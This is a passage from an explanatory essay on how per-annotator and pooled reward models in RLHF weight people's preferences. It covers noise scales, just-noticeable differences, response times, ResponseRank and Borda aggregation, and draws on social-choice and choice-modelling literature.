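The equal weights in this result come from anonymity. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that if a mild continuity condition replaces anonymity, the other requirements still lead to a sum but allow any fixed weights. For example, a rule that counts Ben's utilities twice is also unaffected by shifts, and it picks Y over X by 6 to 5.

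Anonymity requires that a person's name make no difference. Learned rewards are measured in noise units, so swapping two people's learned rewards is the same as swapping their utilities only if both people have the same noise scale. Suppose a developer applies anonymity to learned rewards and treats (3, 0) and (0, 3) as tied, where Ana's reward is listed first and Ben's second. In the move from (0, 3) to (3, 0), Ana gains 3 units and Ben loses 3. If Ben's noise scale is twice Ana's, he loses twice as much utility as she gains, but the tie treats his loss as no more important than her gain.

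The proof doesn't determine which numbers to use. Suppose one developer sets Ben's noise scale to 1 and another sets it to 2. Both have a fixed unit and a free zero for every person, so both can apply the proof and conclude that only the plain sum treats people alike. But the second developer's numbers for Ben are twice as large, and doubling his rewards switches the higher total from X to Y, as in the earlier example.

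D'Aspremont and Gevers write that, before the theory applies, whoever is judging has to choose utility numbers that are comparable between people. Others may reject that choice, and the theory can do little to settle the dispute.

### Does an admissible sum need a further defence?

A developer might object that this asks for too much, because if the noise scales are equal, the sum is meaningful and is the only rule that satisfies the three conditions.

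A test for invariance excludes rankings that depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers, but passing it doesn't show that the numbers measure anything worth adding. Suppose that, for each response, a developer added up the seconds that annotators spent reading it. A second is the same length for everyone, and zero seconds means the same for everyone, so the total is well defined. That is no reason to train a model to produce the responses that take longest to read. Formal comparability concerns which changes to the numbers we permit, so it doesn't guarantee substantive comparability, which requires that equal numbers represent equal amounts of something that matters.

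Morreau and Weymark identify a related weakness in the standard theory. If everyone's utility number doubles, the numbers alone don't show whether people are twice as well off or someone has halved the unit. The theory requires the same ranking in both cases, although a real improvement might justify a different one, for instance if it lifts the worst-off person above some threshold of hardship. Morreau and Weymark conclude that utility numbers need an interpretation, such as a statement of their unit, before they count as measures of well-being.

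Learned rewards raise this problem for each person separately. Suppose Ben at first picks Y over X 98% of the time, a reward difference of 4, and a month later only 88% of the time, a difference of 2. Ana's reward is 3 higher for X than for Y in both months. The sum favours Y in the first month and X in the second. The switch may be right if Ben has come to care less about the difference. If he is just tired and clicking more carelessly, what he stands to gain or lose has not changed. Both explanations fit his choices equally well, and the sum is formally admissible in both months as long as the developer keeps setting Ben's noise scale to 1.

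The developer could reply that how reliably a person chooses one response over another is what should count, and that utility was never the goal. On that view, the learned reward is already the right quantity, and there is no hidden noise scale to worry about. This position is consistent, but it is an ethical claim about how much each person's preferences should count, and the developer would have to defend it as one.

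## Do more consistent annotators count for more when rewards are summed?

Yes. Person i's learned reward is r_i = u_i / s_i, so a developer who fits a separate reward model to each annotator and adds up the results is computing

Σ r_i = Σ (1 / s_i) · u_i.

The sum of the learned rewards is a weighted sum of utilities in which person i has weight 1 / s_i, where s_i is the noise scale of that person's choices. Someone whose choices are half as noisy as everyone else's counts twice as much. These weights result from software that sets every noise scale to 1, not from a choice by the developer.

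Suppose four annotators judge responses A and B many times. Ana picks A 95% of the time, and Ben, Carla and Dev each pick B 70% of the time. Ana's reward difference is log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 in favour of A. Each of the others has a difference of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in favour of B, which comes to 2.54 for the three of them. The sum favours A by 0.40, although three of the four prefer B. (One reward model fitted to everybody's choices together would favour B, since the four pick A only 46% of the time overall.)

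Whether A should win depends on why Ana's number is so large. If all four have the same noise scale, Ana's utility gap is about three and a half times as big as anyone else's, and a utilitarian should pick A. If all four care equally, the combined utility gap in favor of B is three times Ana's gap in favor of A, and A wins only because Ana is less noisy.

A small difference in noise can change the answer. If Ben, Carla and Dev each have a noise scale of 1, their utility gaps add up to 2.54. Ana's utility gap is 2.94 times her noise scale, so it exceeds their total only if her noise scale is above 0.86. If she is 14% less noisy than they are, total utility favours B, while the sum of learned rewards still favours A.

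Log-odds also grow quickly near certainty. If Ana picked A 99% of the time, only four choices in a hundred would be different, but her reward difference would rise to 4.60 and she would outweigh five people like Ben. At 92%, three of them would outweigh her, whereas in a vote she would count once in every case.

The weights also matter for how researchers judge training methods. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give each user a Bradley–Terry model and ask whether standard methods satisfy users on average. They regard this as a minimal requirement, but the average, like the sum, can only be taken if users' rewards share a common unit.

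### Why one person's rewards are larger than another's

Ben may pick B only 70% of the time because he doesn't care much which response he gets. His small reward difference is then accurate, and a utilitarian would want him to have little influence on this pair. Carla may care a lot but choose just as inconsistently because she is comparing two long legal memos at the end of a shift. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, expertise and interface design among the factors that affect annotators' judgements. Carla's reward difference is as small as Ben's, so the sum treats them identically.

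Dev's choices, by contrast, may look noisy only because the model omits factors that affect them. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, define differences in scale between people as differences in how strongly factors outside the model affect their choices, relative to the factors inside it. A person may respond to the outside factors with complete consistency.

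For example, suppose that Dev likes short answers and funny ones, but the reward model has a feature for length and none for humour. If it had both features, his reward would be 2 higher for the shorter answer and 3 higher for the funnier one. In half of his comparisons the shorter answer is the funnier one, so the difference is 5 and he picks the shorter answer 99% of the time. In the other half the longer answer is funnier, and he picks the shorter one only 27% of the time. Overall he picks the shorter answer in 63% of comparisons, so a model with only the length feature gives him a reward difference of 0.54, just over a quarter of the correct 2. An annotator who likes brevity as much as Dev but doesn't care about humour gets the full 2.

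Personalised reward models could easily make people with unusual tastes count for less when rewards are summed. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which a developer first learns a set of features from many annotators' choices. To add a new person, the developer freezes the features and fits only that person's weights on them, which takes just a few comparisons. Barreto and colleagues designed the method to work even for people whose preferences don't appear in the training data, but a weighted combination of features can express only the tastes that those features cover. If nobody in the original group cared about humour, the model may have no feature for it, and people who do care will seem noisier than they are. They would then count for less even on questions where their tastes are ordinary.

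A developer can check for this by showing people the same pair twice. Dev will mostly give the same answer both times if humour explains his choices, but will often give different answers if he is wavering. Repeated pairs can't distinguish Ben from Carla, though, because someone who cares little and someone who cares but judges carelessly will both change their answers.

The amount of data matters too. Suppose two people both pick one response 88% of the time, and the penalty on large rewards is the one used earlier, ρ · d²/2 with ρ = 1. The person who picked it in 22 of 25 comparisons gets a fitted difference of 1.51. The person who picked it in 880 of 1,000 gets 1.97, and therefore counts for about 30% more. With a weaker penalty, the fitted difference can instead be too large. Someone with an 88% preference has a 28% chance of picking the same response ten times in a row. If that happens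 and ρ is 0.1, their fitted difference is 3.36, which is more than Ana's.

Some statistical methods pull a person's estimates towards the population average instead of towards zero. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2007) points out that when these methods assume normally distributed tastes, they pull the estimates for unusual people especially hard towards the average, and that overcoming this may take a very large amount of data per person. When rewards are summed, this is arguably worse than giving a person less weight. If most people prefer A, someone who prefers B but has given only a few judgements can end up with a fitted reward that favours A, and so count towards A in the sum.

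Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), who fit rewards to individual users in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, warn that the learned scales may vary vastly from one user to another, because a comparison carries no information about the scale of rewards. They worry that this makes it harder to train a policy on many users' rewards, so they bound the rewards. The same differences in scale also determine whose preferences win when a developer adds the rewards up.

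### Agreement counts as consistency in a group

As in the earlier example of united and divided groups, disagreement within a group shrinks its fitted reward, much as noise does for one person. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. Even if everyone is certain, the fitted difference for the whole population is log(51/49) = 0.04, the same as for a single person who could hardly tell the responses apart.

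Some of this shrinkage is legitimate, because gains to some members and losses to others partly cancel when we average them. But the fitted reward shrinks more than that. Suppose every member of a group has a noise scale of 1 and picks their favourite of A and B 95% of the time, so that everyone feels equally strongly.

| Members who prefer A | Share of choices for A | Average of members' reward differences | Fitted difference for the group |
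|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| 80% | 77% | 1.77 | 1.21 |
| 60% | 59% | 0.59 | 0.36 |

When the group splits 80 to 20, the fitted difference is about two-thirds of the true average.

Suppose there is also a second group of the same size, whose members all pick B 80% of the time. Its fitted difference is 1.39 in favour of B. If the first group splits 80 to 20 in favour of A, the sum of the two fitted rewards favours B, by 1.39 to 1.21. But A has the higher total utility, because the average member of the first group gains 1.77 from A and the average member of the second loses 1.39. The summed reward favours B because the second group's members agree with each other and the first group's don't. Everyone in this example has the same noise scale, so measuring each individual's noise perfectly would not remove the error.

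How a developer draws the groups therefore affects how much each one counts. If the developer fits separate models to the two camps in the first group and weights them by size, the result is 0.8 × 2.94 − 0.2 × 2.94 = 1.77, which is correct. When one model is fitted to a whole group, a narrow group with similar members loses little weight, while a broad category such as "users over 50" may lose a lot.

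### What economists found about scale and taste

Economists and market researchers have worked on this problem for decades because they fit almost the same model to choices between products. In their version, a person's utility for a product is a weighted sum of its features, and the fitted weights are the true weights divided by the person's noise scale.

In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere warned against comparing fitted weights directly between groups. Suppose one group's fitted weights on accuracy and brevity are 2 and 1, and another group's are 1 and 0.5. The second group may care less about both, or it may have the same tastes but make choices that are twice as noisy. Swait and Louviere proposed fitting a single factor that rescales all of one group's weights, then testing whether any differences remain. If none do, the groups agree about the relative importance of every feature.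 The factor of 2 could still reflect either noise or strength of feeling, and the test can't separate them unless we assume that one of these is the same in both groups.

Researchers modeling consumer choice had usually assumed that each person's weights come from a normal distribution. To account for differences in scale, Fiebig and colleagues gave each person an additional factor that multiplies all of their weights by the same amount. They tested this on ten surveys in which people chose between medical procedures, mobile phones, food deliveries, holidays or charge cards. On the two statistical criteria they found most reliable for comparing the models, a model with the extra factor beat the usual one on all ten surveys. It better described both people who decide almost entirely on one feature and people who choose almost at random.

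The factor also accounted for a much larger share of the improvement in the surveys about medical care and mobile phones than in those about pizza, holidays and charge cards. Fiebig and colleagues tentatively suggest that scale differs more between people when the options are complicated. If so, we should expect large differences in scale between annotators who compare long technical answers.

As with Ana's utilities and noise scale, multiplying all of a person's weights and errors by the same number leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so a researcher can always rewrite differences in noise as differences in weights. Hess and Train show that many researchers were therefore wrong to infer that some consumers are noisier than others. Fiebig and colleagues had acknowledged this equivalence themselves. Their ten surveys are compatible with everyone being equally noisy and some people caring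 more about everything.

The correlation between weights can't separate differences in preference from differences in noise either. Hess and Train describe buyers of household appliances who can get a rebate or cheap financing. Some buyers respond strongly to both offers, which makes the two weights rise and fall together. Others dislike borrowing and so prefer rebates, which pushes the weights in opposite directions. Differences in noise would also make the weights rise and fall together. A researcher who estimates a correlation of 0.3 between the weights can't tell how much of it comes from each source. A researcher whose model allows only for differences in noise will attribute the whole pattern to noise.

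Hess and Train end with a long list of mistaken statements about this from papers and referees' reports. The point is now routinely taught, and slides from the Choice Modelling Academy (2025) say that a sufficiently flexible model can allow for variation in scale "but of course cannot disentangle it".

Economists have one advantage over AI developers because their surveys often include prices. Dividing a person's weight on a feature by their weight on price cancels the noise scale and gives the amount of money the person would pay for the feature. Annotators don't pay for responses, so preference data contain no price to divide by. Adding up amounts of money would also raise an ethical problem, because a rich person may offer more for something than a poor person who wants it more.

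### Weighting annotators by reliability

The extra weight for consistent people described so far is accidental, but crowdsourcing researchers often weight people by their reliability on purpose. Chen and colleagues adapted the Bradley–Terry model for this in 2013. Their model estimates a single set of scores for the items and, for each annotator, the probability of agreeing with the correct order of a pair. An annotator who agrees only half the time has no influence on the scores. One of their applications was ranking texts by reading difficulty.

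The four annotators show why this makes sense for a factual question. Suppose A and B are two passages and we want to know which is harder for schoolchildren. From test questions with known answers, we have found that Ana is right 95% of the time and the other three are right 70% of the time. Ana says that A is harder, and the others say B. If their errors are independent and we had no opinion beforehand, the odds that A is harder are

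(0.95/0.05) / (0.7/0.3)³ = 19 / 12.7 = 1.5,

or a 60% chance. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.40, which is exactly the margin by which the sum of rewards favoured A. When there is a right answer, adding log-odds is the correct way to combine the evidence, and one reliable person should sometimes outweigh three unreliable ones.

Suppose instead that A is a detailed answer, B is a brief one, and the annotators are reporting which they would rather receive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives this as a case where there may be no single correct preference, since some users find detail helpful and others find it verbose. Ana's 95% is then evidence only about what Ana likes, and not about what Ben would like. The calculation still gives 0.40, but this no longer corresponds to a 60% chance that some fact is true.

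Reliability weighting can do harm if a developer applies it to questions of taste. Without test questions, developers usually estimate reliability from agreement with other annotators. Someone who always prefers brief answers will then look unreliable, however consistent they are, if most others prefer detailed ones. Weighting by 1 / s_i avoids this defect because, with a separate reward model for each person, it gives more weight to people whose own choices are consistent. But that consistency is weaker evidence of reliability on factual questions, where someone who always picks the longer passage as the harder one is consistent and often wrong.

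Many comparisons involve both fact and preference. Two answers to a medical question may differ in whether the dose is right and in how gently they break bad news. A developer could reasonably give a pharmacist's judgment more weight on the dose, but has no obvious reason to do so on the tone.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

A developer can also leave inconsistent people out, which sets their weight to zero. If we drop Ben, Carla and Dev for changing their minds too often, A wins by 2.94 instead of 0.40.

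The best argument for giving more consistent annotators more weight is that inconsistent answers may not express preferences at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should establish whether annotators' responses are preferences before asking how to combine them. They draw on a long line of survey research which found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, they found 44 cases in which the same person had rated exactly the same exchange more than once and given scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator had rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They judged that in 25 of the 44 cases there was no real preference to measure, and that in another 14 people had put a preference together on the spot, from whatever struck them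 at the time.

If they are right about the greeting, a utilitarian has nothing to add up, and a weight of zero does no harm. The consequences are less clear when the filter removes all of a person's ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases and moved the average rating by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Both figures need careful interpretation.

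The data come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which the same 100 people rated 150 prompts on a scale from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators at the median level of inconsistency and found that the more consistent half gave ratings 13.19 points higher on average. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half that difference, or 6.6 points.

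The 18.6% is harder to check, because Ghafouri and colleagues don't say how many prompts it is based on. In an appendix, they draw samples of five annotators and report that the verdict changes on 17 prompts when the samples include only consistent annotators, and on 11 when they include only inconsistent ones. Seventeen out of 150 is 11%. Adding the other 11 prompts gives 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the two. If it does, removing inconsistent annotators changed the verdict on about one prompt in nine, rather than nearly one in five.

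A bigger problem is that the measure of inconsistency can count sensible distinctions as inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator, they divided how much the ratings varied within a theme by how much they varied in equally large random sets of that annotator's ratings. Someone who gives similar ratings to everything in a theme therefore counts as consistent. But Li and colleagues deliberately generated their prompts at different levels of harm, from innocent questions to plainly dangerous requests. An annotator who rates a question about the history of poisons at 5 and a request for a poison recipe at 95 would count as less consistent than one who rates anything that mentions poison at 95.

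That might help explain why the consistent annotators were also the stricter ones. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that inconsistency shifts ratings in one direction, rather than adding random noise that cancels out. It could also mean that the filter removes people who judge each request on its details and keeps people who judge by topic. Either way, filtering makes the resulting standard of harm stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits and political views explained little or none of the inconsistency, so on these data the filter wouldn't obviously exclude one social group, but it would still favour the stricter side of a disagreement about what counts as harmful.

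Their evidence on wording is a more direct sign of unstable judgement. When two prompts made the same request in different words, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request to override a reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The test used only three pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged for themselves which prompts were equivalent, but a considered view of harm seems unlikely to produce a gap of 100 points.

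Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. They also suggest milder options, such as giving inconsistent annotators less weight or excluding particular responses. Excluding responses seems easier to defend when the developer wants to add up people's preferences. The annotator who rated the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100 may have firm views about medical advice, which would be lost if the developer excluded the annotator entirely. Discarding only those three ratings loses almost nothing.

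## Can choice noise serve as a common unit of preference strength?

A developer who sets every noise scale to 1 could defend this as a deliberate choice to measure each annotator's gains and losses in units of that annotator's noise, and to count one unit equally for everyone. Economists have argued about nearly the same proposal since the nineteenth century.

### Counting noticeable differences

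Psychologists call the smallest difference that a person can reliably detect, usually meaning 75% of the time, a just-noticeable difference, or JND. We can define Ana's JND for preferences as the utility gap at which she picks the better response 75% of the time. The odds are then 3 to 1, so under the Bradley–Terry model the gap is log(3) · s_i, or about 1.1 times her noise scale. A learned reward difference of 2.2 is therefore about two JNDs for any annotator, and a developer who adds up learned rewards is adding up JNDs.

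Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881 that the smallest perceivable increase in pleasure should count equally whoever feels it. In 1952 Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz made a similar proposal for combining rankings. They assumed that each person can sort options into a limited number of levels and that moving up one level matters equally for everyone, so a group can rank options by adding up the levels each person gives them.

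Yew-Kwang Ng derived the sum in 1975 from the principle that, roughly, if at least half of the people prefer X to Y and nobody prefers Y to X, then X is better for society. Suppose moving from Y to X raises Ana's utility by slightly more than one JND and lowers Ben's by slightly less than one. Ana prefers X and Ben can't tell the difference, so X is better. X is also better if they swap places. One of Ana's JNDs must therefore count exactly as much as one of Ben's, because otherwise the sum could give the wrong answer in one of these two cases.

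Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, object that this principle lets society take things from people as long as they don't notice, which seems deceptive. Ng replies that the same exchange between Ana and Ben is also acceptable under their formula. He adds that the two results are the same. Argenziano and Gilboa call theirs weighted because they divide each person's utility by that person's JND, while he measures utility in JNDs from the start.

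### Deriving the sum from one person at a time

Argenziano and Gilboa start from an example by the psychologist Duncan Luce. Nobody can taste the difference between a cup of coffee with n grains of sugar and one with n + 1. If indifference carried over from each cup to the next, nobody would care how much sugar was in their coffee. Luce avoids this conclusion with a model in which person i prefers x to y only if u(x) − u(y) exceeds a threshold δ_i, the person's just-noticeable difference (JND).

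Thresholds give the numbers more meaning than a plain ranking does. If Ana prefers X to Y by between four and five JNDs, and Y to Z by between one and two, then the gap between X and Y is the larger one under any numbering that keeps her threshold fixed.

Argenziano and Gilboa assume that society also has a threshold below which it treats two options as equally good. They add a single axiom, Consistency, which requires that when two options differ only in what one person gets, society prefers one of them if and only if that person does.

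To derive the sum, we can measure social welfare so that society's threshold is 1. If Ana's utility rises by exactly one JND and nothing changes for Ben, she doesn't notice, so welfare can't rise by more than 1. If her utility rises by slightly more than one JND, she does notice, so welfare must rise by more than 1. Because welfare changes continuously, one JND for Ana must raise it by exactly 1. One JND for Ben also raises it by 1, whatever Ana's utility is. If Ana gains three JNDs and Ben loses two, welfare rises by 3 − 2 = 1.

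This argument establishes the sum only for whole numbers of JNDs. To cover fractions of a JND, Argenziano and Gilboa suggest repeating it with detection rates closer and closer to 50%, which makes the steps smaller. Society would then have to satisfy Consistency at every detection rate.

The theorem derives both addition and equal weights from a modest axiom, but it doesn't establish how much a JND is worth to anyone. The equal weights come from the "only if" half of the axiom, which requires society to ignore any change that the affected person can't notice. Without that half, society could give Ben's JNDs three times the weight of Ana's and still agree with each of them whenever they noticed a difference. The "only if" half rules out those weights because an improvement of 0.4 JNDs, which Ben wouldn't notice, would raise welfare by 1.2 and so cross society's threshold.

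Argenziano and Gilboa defend this half by saying that such differences are too small to worry about. That is plausible for each person separately, but it ties society's concern to each person's sensitivity. If Ana notices any delay of more than one minute and Ben notices only delays of more than ten, society has to ignore a nine-minute delay for Ben and care about a two-minute delay for Ana. Someone who doubts that Ana's and Ben's JNDs are equally important has no reason to accept this.

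The axiom also rules out a society that has no threshold and ranks every pair of options exactly. Argenziano and Gilboa say one could cover this case by replacing the "only if" half with an explicit condition that one JND matters equally whoever receives it. But this is the claim critics of the proposal reject.

Ng also notes that consistency is compelling only if people care solely about what they themselves receive, since otherwise a change for Ana could also affect Ben. He suggests holding other people's utility levels fixed instead of their possessions. The proof still works, but applying it then requires more information than people's choices about their own consumption provide. This matters for a language model that gives everyone the same answers, because changing an answer rarely affects only one person.

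### Does finer discrimination justify a larger claim?

The best argument for counting JNDs is that it agrees with many common judgements about who needs something more. Argenziano and Gilboa give the example of a parking space near an entrance. A disabled driver may notice every extra hundred metres, while another driver hardly notices them, so the space provides more JNDs to the disabled driver. Similarly, a starving person notices the first dollar of food, but someone who spends $500 a day doesn't notice another dollar. Under Weber's law in perception, the JND is a fixed proportion of the quantity. If the law applied to income, going from $10 to $20 a day would contain as many JNDs as going from $100 to $200.

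Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen objected that being able to make finer distinctions doesn't give a person a larger claim on society. Edgeworth (1881), in *Mathematical Psychics*, took the opposite view. He held that people with a greater capacity for pleasure should generally receive more, and he found a utilitarian basis for the privileges of birth, talent and the male sex in "supposed differences of capacity". He also derived a rule under which people below a certain capacity would have no children. He did accept equal shares in a famine, because he thought refined pleasures couldn't make up for extreme hardship. Edgeworth had no measurements to support his assumptions about women and the lower classes, but Arrow and Sen would reject the larger shares even if measurements showed that the differences in sensitivity were real.

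Argenziano and Gilboa discuss a milder version of the problem. A wine connoisseur and a novice have to share a fine bottle and an ordinary one. The connoisseur, perhaps because wealth paid for years of practice, perceives many JNDs between the two, so the rule gives the connoisseur the fine bottle. They reply that the novice can learn. In their two-period model, drinking good wine makes the novice more sensitive, so it can be worth giving the novice some in the first period to produce more JNDs in the second.

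This reply works only if the novice learns fast enough. In their formula, each person's utility from good wine is a sensitivity multiplied by the logarithm of one plus the amount. Suppose there is one fine bottle per period, the connoisseur's sensitivity is 10, and the novice's starts at 0.1 and can never exceed 0.2. Then the connoisseur should get all the wine in both periods. Defenders could accept this and argue that someone who can barely tell the bottles apart loses very little.

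Counting JNDs is harder to accept as a measure when someone makes few distinctions but cares a lot about them. For example, Ana, a professional editor, might perceive twelve JNDs between a clumsy explanation of a tax form and an elegant one. Ben might perceive only three, but be unable to fill in the form with the clumsy version. Counting JNDs would give Ana's preference four times the weight of Ben's.

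Ng argues that people resist adding utilities because they discount twice. We rightly give less weight to a rich person's extra dollar, but a utility scale already includes that discount, so we have no reason to give less weight to a well-off person's extra unit of utility. This answers people who want to give priority to the worst off, but it doesn't show that JNDs measure Ben's utility in the first place. Ng could say that the right unit is a just-perceivable increase in happiness, and that Ben's frustration contains many such steps. Even if so, a developer can't count those steps from Ben's choices between pairs of responses. Ng himself thinks market data are usually too coarse for such comparisons and that experiments may be needed.

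If the argument succeeds, it makes people's gains and losses comparable, but not their levels. Argenziano and Gilboa regard this as an advantage, because nobody has to assume that "misery" or "bliss" means the same thing to everyone.

### Does noise reflect strength of preference?

Even someone who accepts the ethical argument should ask what causes the noise in preference data. Annotators can usually see that two essays differ, but they waver because working out which is better takes effort.

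Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this effort. He assumes that the log-odds of choosing one response over another are

η + β · Δ,

where Δ is the difference in reward that the annotator would find after full consideration, β is how much attention the comparison gets, and η is a default, such as a habit of choosing the more familiar format. The formula is a simplification inspired by a theory in which people pay attention only as far as it seems worth the effort. If Ana picks A over B 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1, and at least three explanations fit equally well:

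| Explanation | β | Δ | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight preference for A, full attention | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong preference for A, little attention | 0.25 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference for B, habit favouring A | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Xing proves that if β and η can vary from pair to pair, any set of rewards is consistent with any choice probabilities. Without defaults, this is the earlier case of noise that varies from pair to pair, where choices still determine the order of the responses they compare. Collecting more choices doesn't help, since each one depends on the same combination of reward, attention and default. The Bradley–Terry model avoids the problem by assuming equal attention to every comparison and no defaults.

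When attention does vary, a Bradley–Terry model can even get the order wrong. In Xing's example, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and people usually choose the better option in every pair. They pick A over B and A over C 60% of the time, but B over C 88% of the time, because the difference between B and C is easy to spot. A model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives A a reward of 0.98 and B 1.11, so it ranks B first.

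Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If a single score for each model explained the votes, the log-odds around any loop (A over B, B over C, C over A) would add up to zero, apart from sampling error. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in log-odds unexplained, compared with an average of 2.5% expected from chance alone. The excess is statistically significant but small, and Xing acknowledges that it might come from pooling different people and prompts rather than from differences in attention.

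More direct evidence that noise varies between people comes from a perception experiment that Xing reanalysed. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the true difference, from zero to three steps. One step changed the log-odds by 0.45 for the least sensitive participant and by 2.70 for the most sensitive. The first person therefore needed a difference of about 2.4 steps to be right 75% of the time, and the second needed about 0.4. This sixfold gap in sensitivity is not evidence that the second person cared six times as much about the angles. Comparing texts is a different task, but the experiment shows that noise can vary a great deal between people for reasons unrelated to how much is at stake for them.

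### What response times can add

People tend to decide faster when the difference between the options is large. In the same experiment, responses took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, but its response time revealed a little (0.035 bits per choice, by Xing's estimate).

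Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, showed how response times can replace assumptions about the shape of the error. Suppose Ana picks A 60% of the time. She might usually lean slightly towards A but occasionally feel a strong pull towards B, so that B has the higher average utility. If errors can be lopsided, choice frequencies alone can't rule this out. But suppose she also decides faster when the pull she feels at that moment is stronger. If she chooses A at least as often as B within every possible time limit, then pulls above any given strength are towards A at least as often as towards B, so B can't have the higher average utility.

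Response times can also help distinguish someone who answers carelessly from someone who finds a comparison difficult. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions, a person accumulates noisy evidence at an average speed v until it reaches a limit a for one option. If the noise in the evidence has a variance of 1 per second, the log-odds of choosing the better option are 2va and the average decision takes (a/v) · tanh(va) seconds. Two annotators with va = 1 will both choose correctly 88% of the time. If one has v = 1 and a = 1, decisions take 0.76 seconds on average. If the other has v = 0.5 and a = 2, they take 3.05 seconds. The slower annotator gathers evidence half as fast but is more careful, waiting for twice as much evidence before choosing.

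v depends on how quickly someone reads and thinks as well as on how strongly they prefer one option, so comparing it between annotators doesn't reliably compare their strength of preference. A slower annotator may care just as much but take in less evidence per second. The approach of Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer has the same limit. If we double all of Ana's utilities and errors, and assume that a given utility gap now affects her speed as a gap half that size did before, her choices and response times stay the same, so response times don't fix her unit of utility relative to Ben's.

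### ResponseRank

Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank around this limit. It ranks comparisons by apparent preference strength only within groups where a signal such as response time should mean roughly the same thing. When the signal is response time or an annotator's own statement that a preference was clear or slight, each group contains comparisons from only one annotator. Only the order within a group matters, so it makes no difference if Ben takes twice as long as Ana on every comparison.

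The training penalty rewards fitted differences that follow this ranking. Consider two comparisons where the first preference appears stronger. If the fitted differences are d₁ and d₂, the model gives the observed ranking a probability of

e^(d₁) / (e^(d₁) + e^(d₂) + 1) × e^(d₂) / (e^(d₂) + 1).

The 1s represent an imaginary comparison with a difference of zero, which always ranks last. The penalty is the negative logarithm of this probability. It is 0.72 if the stronger preference has a fitted difference of 2 and the weaker one has 1, and 1.53 if these are swapped, so training favours giving the stronger preference the larger difference. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

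Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of responses. They measured performance on RewardBench 2, a separate test of whether reward models pick the better response.

| Signal of strength | Compared within each annotator? | Result on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | no | 3.0 points better than Bradley–Terry |
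| Stated strength (clear or slight) | yes | 0.6 points better, not statistically significant |
| Response time | yes | poor |

Response times may have done badly because annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference and explain it, which added time unrelated to the choice. Agreement among annotators worked best, reaching the final Bradley–Terry score with about 30% fewer comparisons. But agreement doesn't measure how strongly any one person prefers an option, since people with strong preferences can split evenly. It can still help train an accurate reward model, because it shows which judgements other people are likely to share.

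RewardBench 2 also tests whether a reward model picks the right response, not whether the sizes of its reward differences are correct. The direct evidence about sizes still comes from the simulations described earlier.

ResponseRank can therefore learn only relative strength within one person from that annotator's signals. This is useful when noise varies from pair to pair. If Ana's response times or stated strengths reliably rank her preferences from strongest to weakest, then with enough comparisons they can put her utilities on an interval scale instead of an ordinal one. Doing this for every annotator moves the group from the independent monotone class to the independent affine class, where adding their utilities is still meaningless. If Ben cared half as much about every comparison, his preferences would have the same ranking by strength, and ResponseRank would train on the same data.

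To compare preference strength between people, a developer would have to assume that the same signal indicates the same strength in each person. If Ana answers in two seconds and Ben in four, the developer can infer that Ana's preference is stronger only by assuming that equally strong preferences would take them equally long. The developer can't test that assumption using their choices or response times.

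## What does one reward model trained on everyone's comparisons add up?

Most developers put everyone's comparisons in one dataset and fit a pooled reward model, which ignores who made which choice. In the earlier example, Ana picks A 95% of the time and the other three annotators each pick it 30% of the time. The sum of their separate rewards is 0.40 higher for A. But if all four judge the pair equally often, A wins (95 + 3 × 30) / 4 = 46.25% of the comparisons, and the pooled reward is 0.15 higher for B. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove this difference, because pooling averages how often people choose A instead of summing their rewards.

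### Ranking by Borda score

With two responses, the pooled model gives the higher reward to the one annotators prefer more often. With three or more, it ranks them by Borda score, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the rule for voting in the eighteenth century. Halpern and colleagues report that the mathematics was rediscovered several times, and they credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell with restating it for RLHF.

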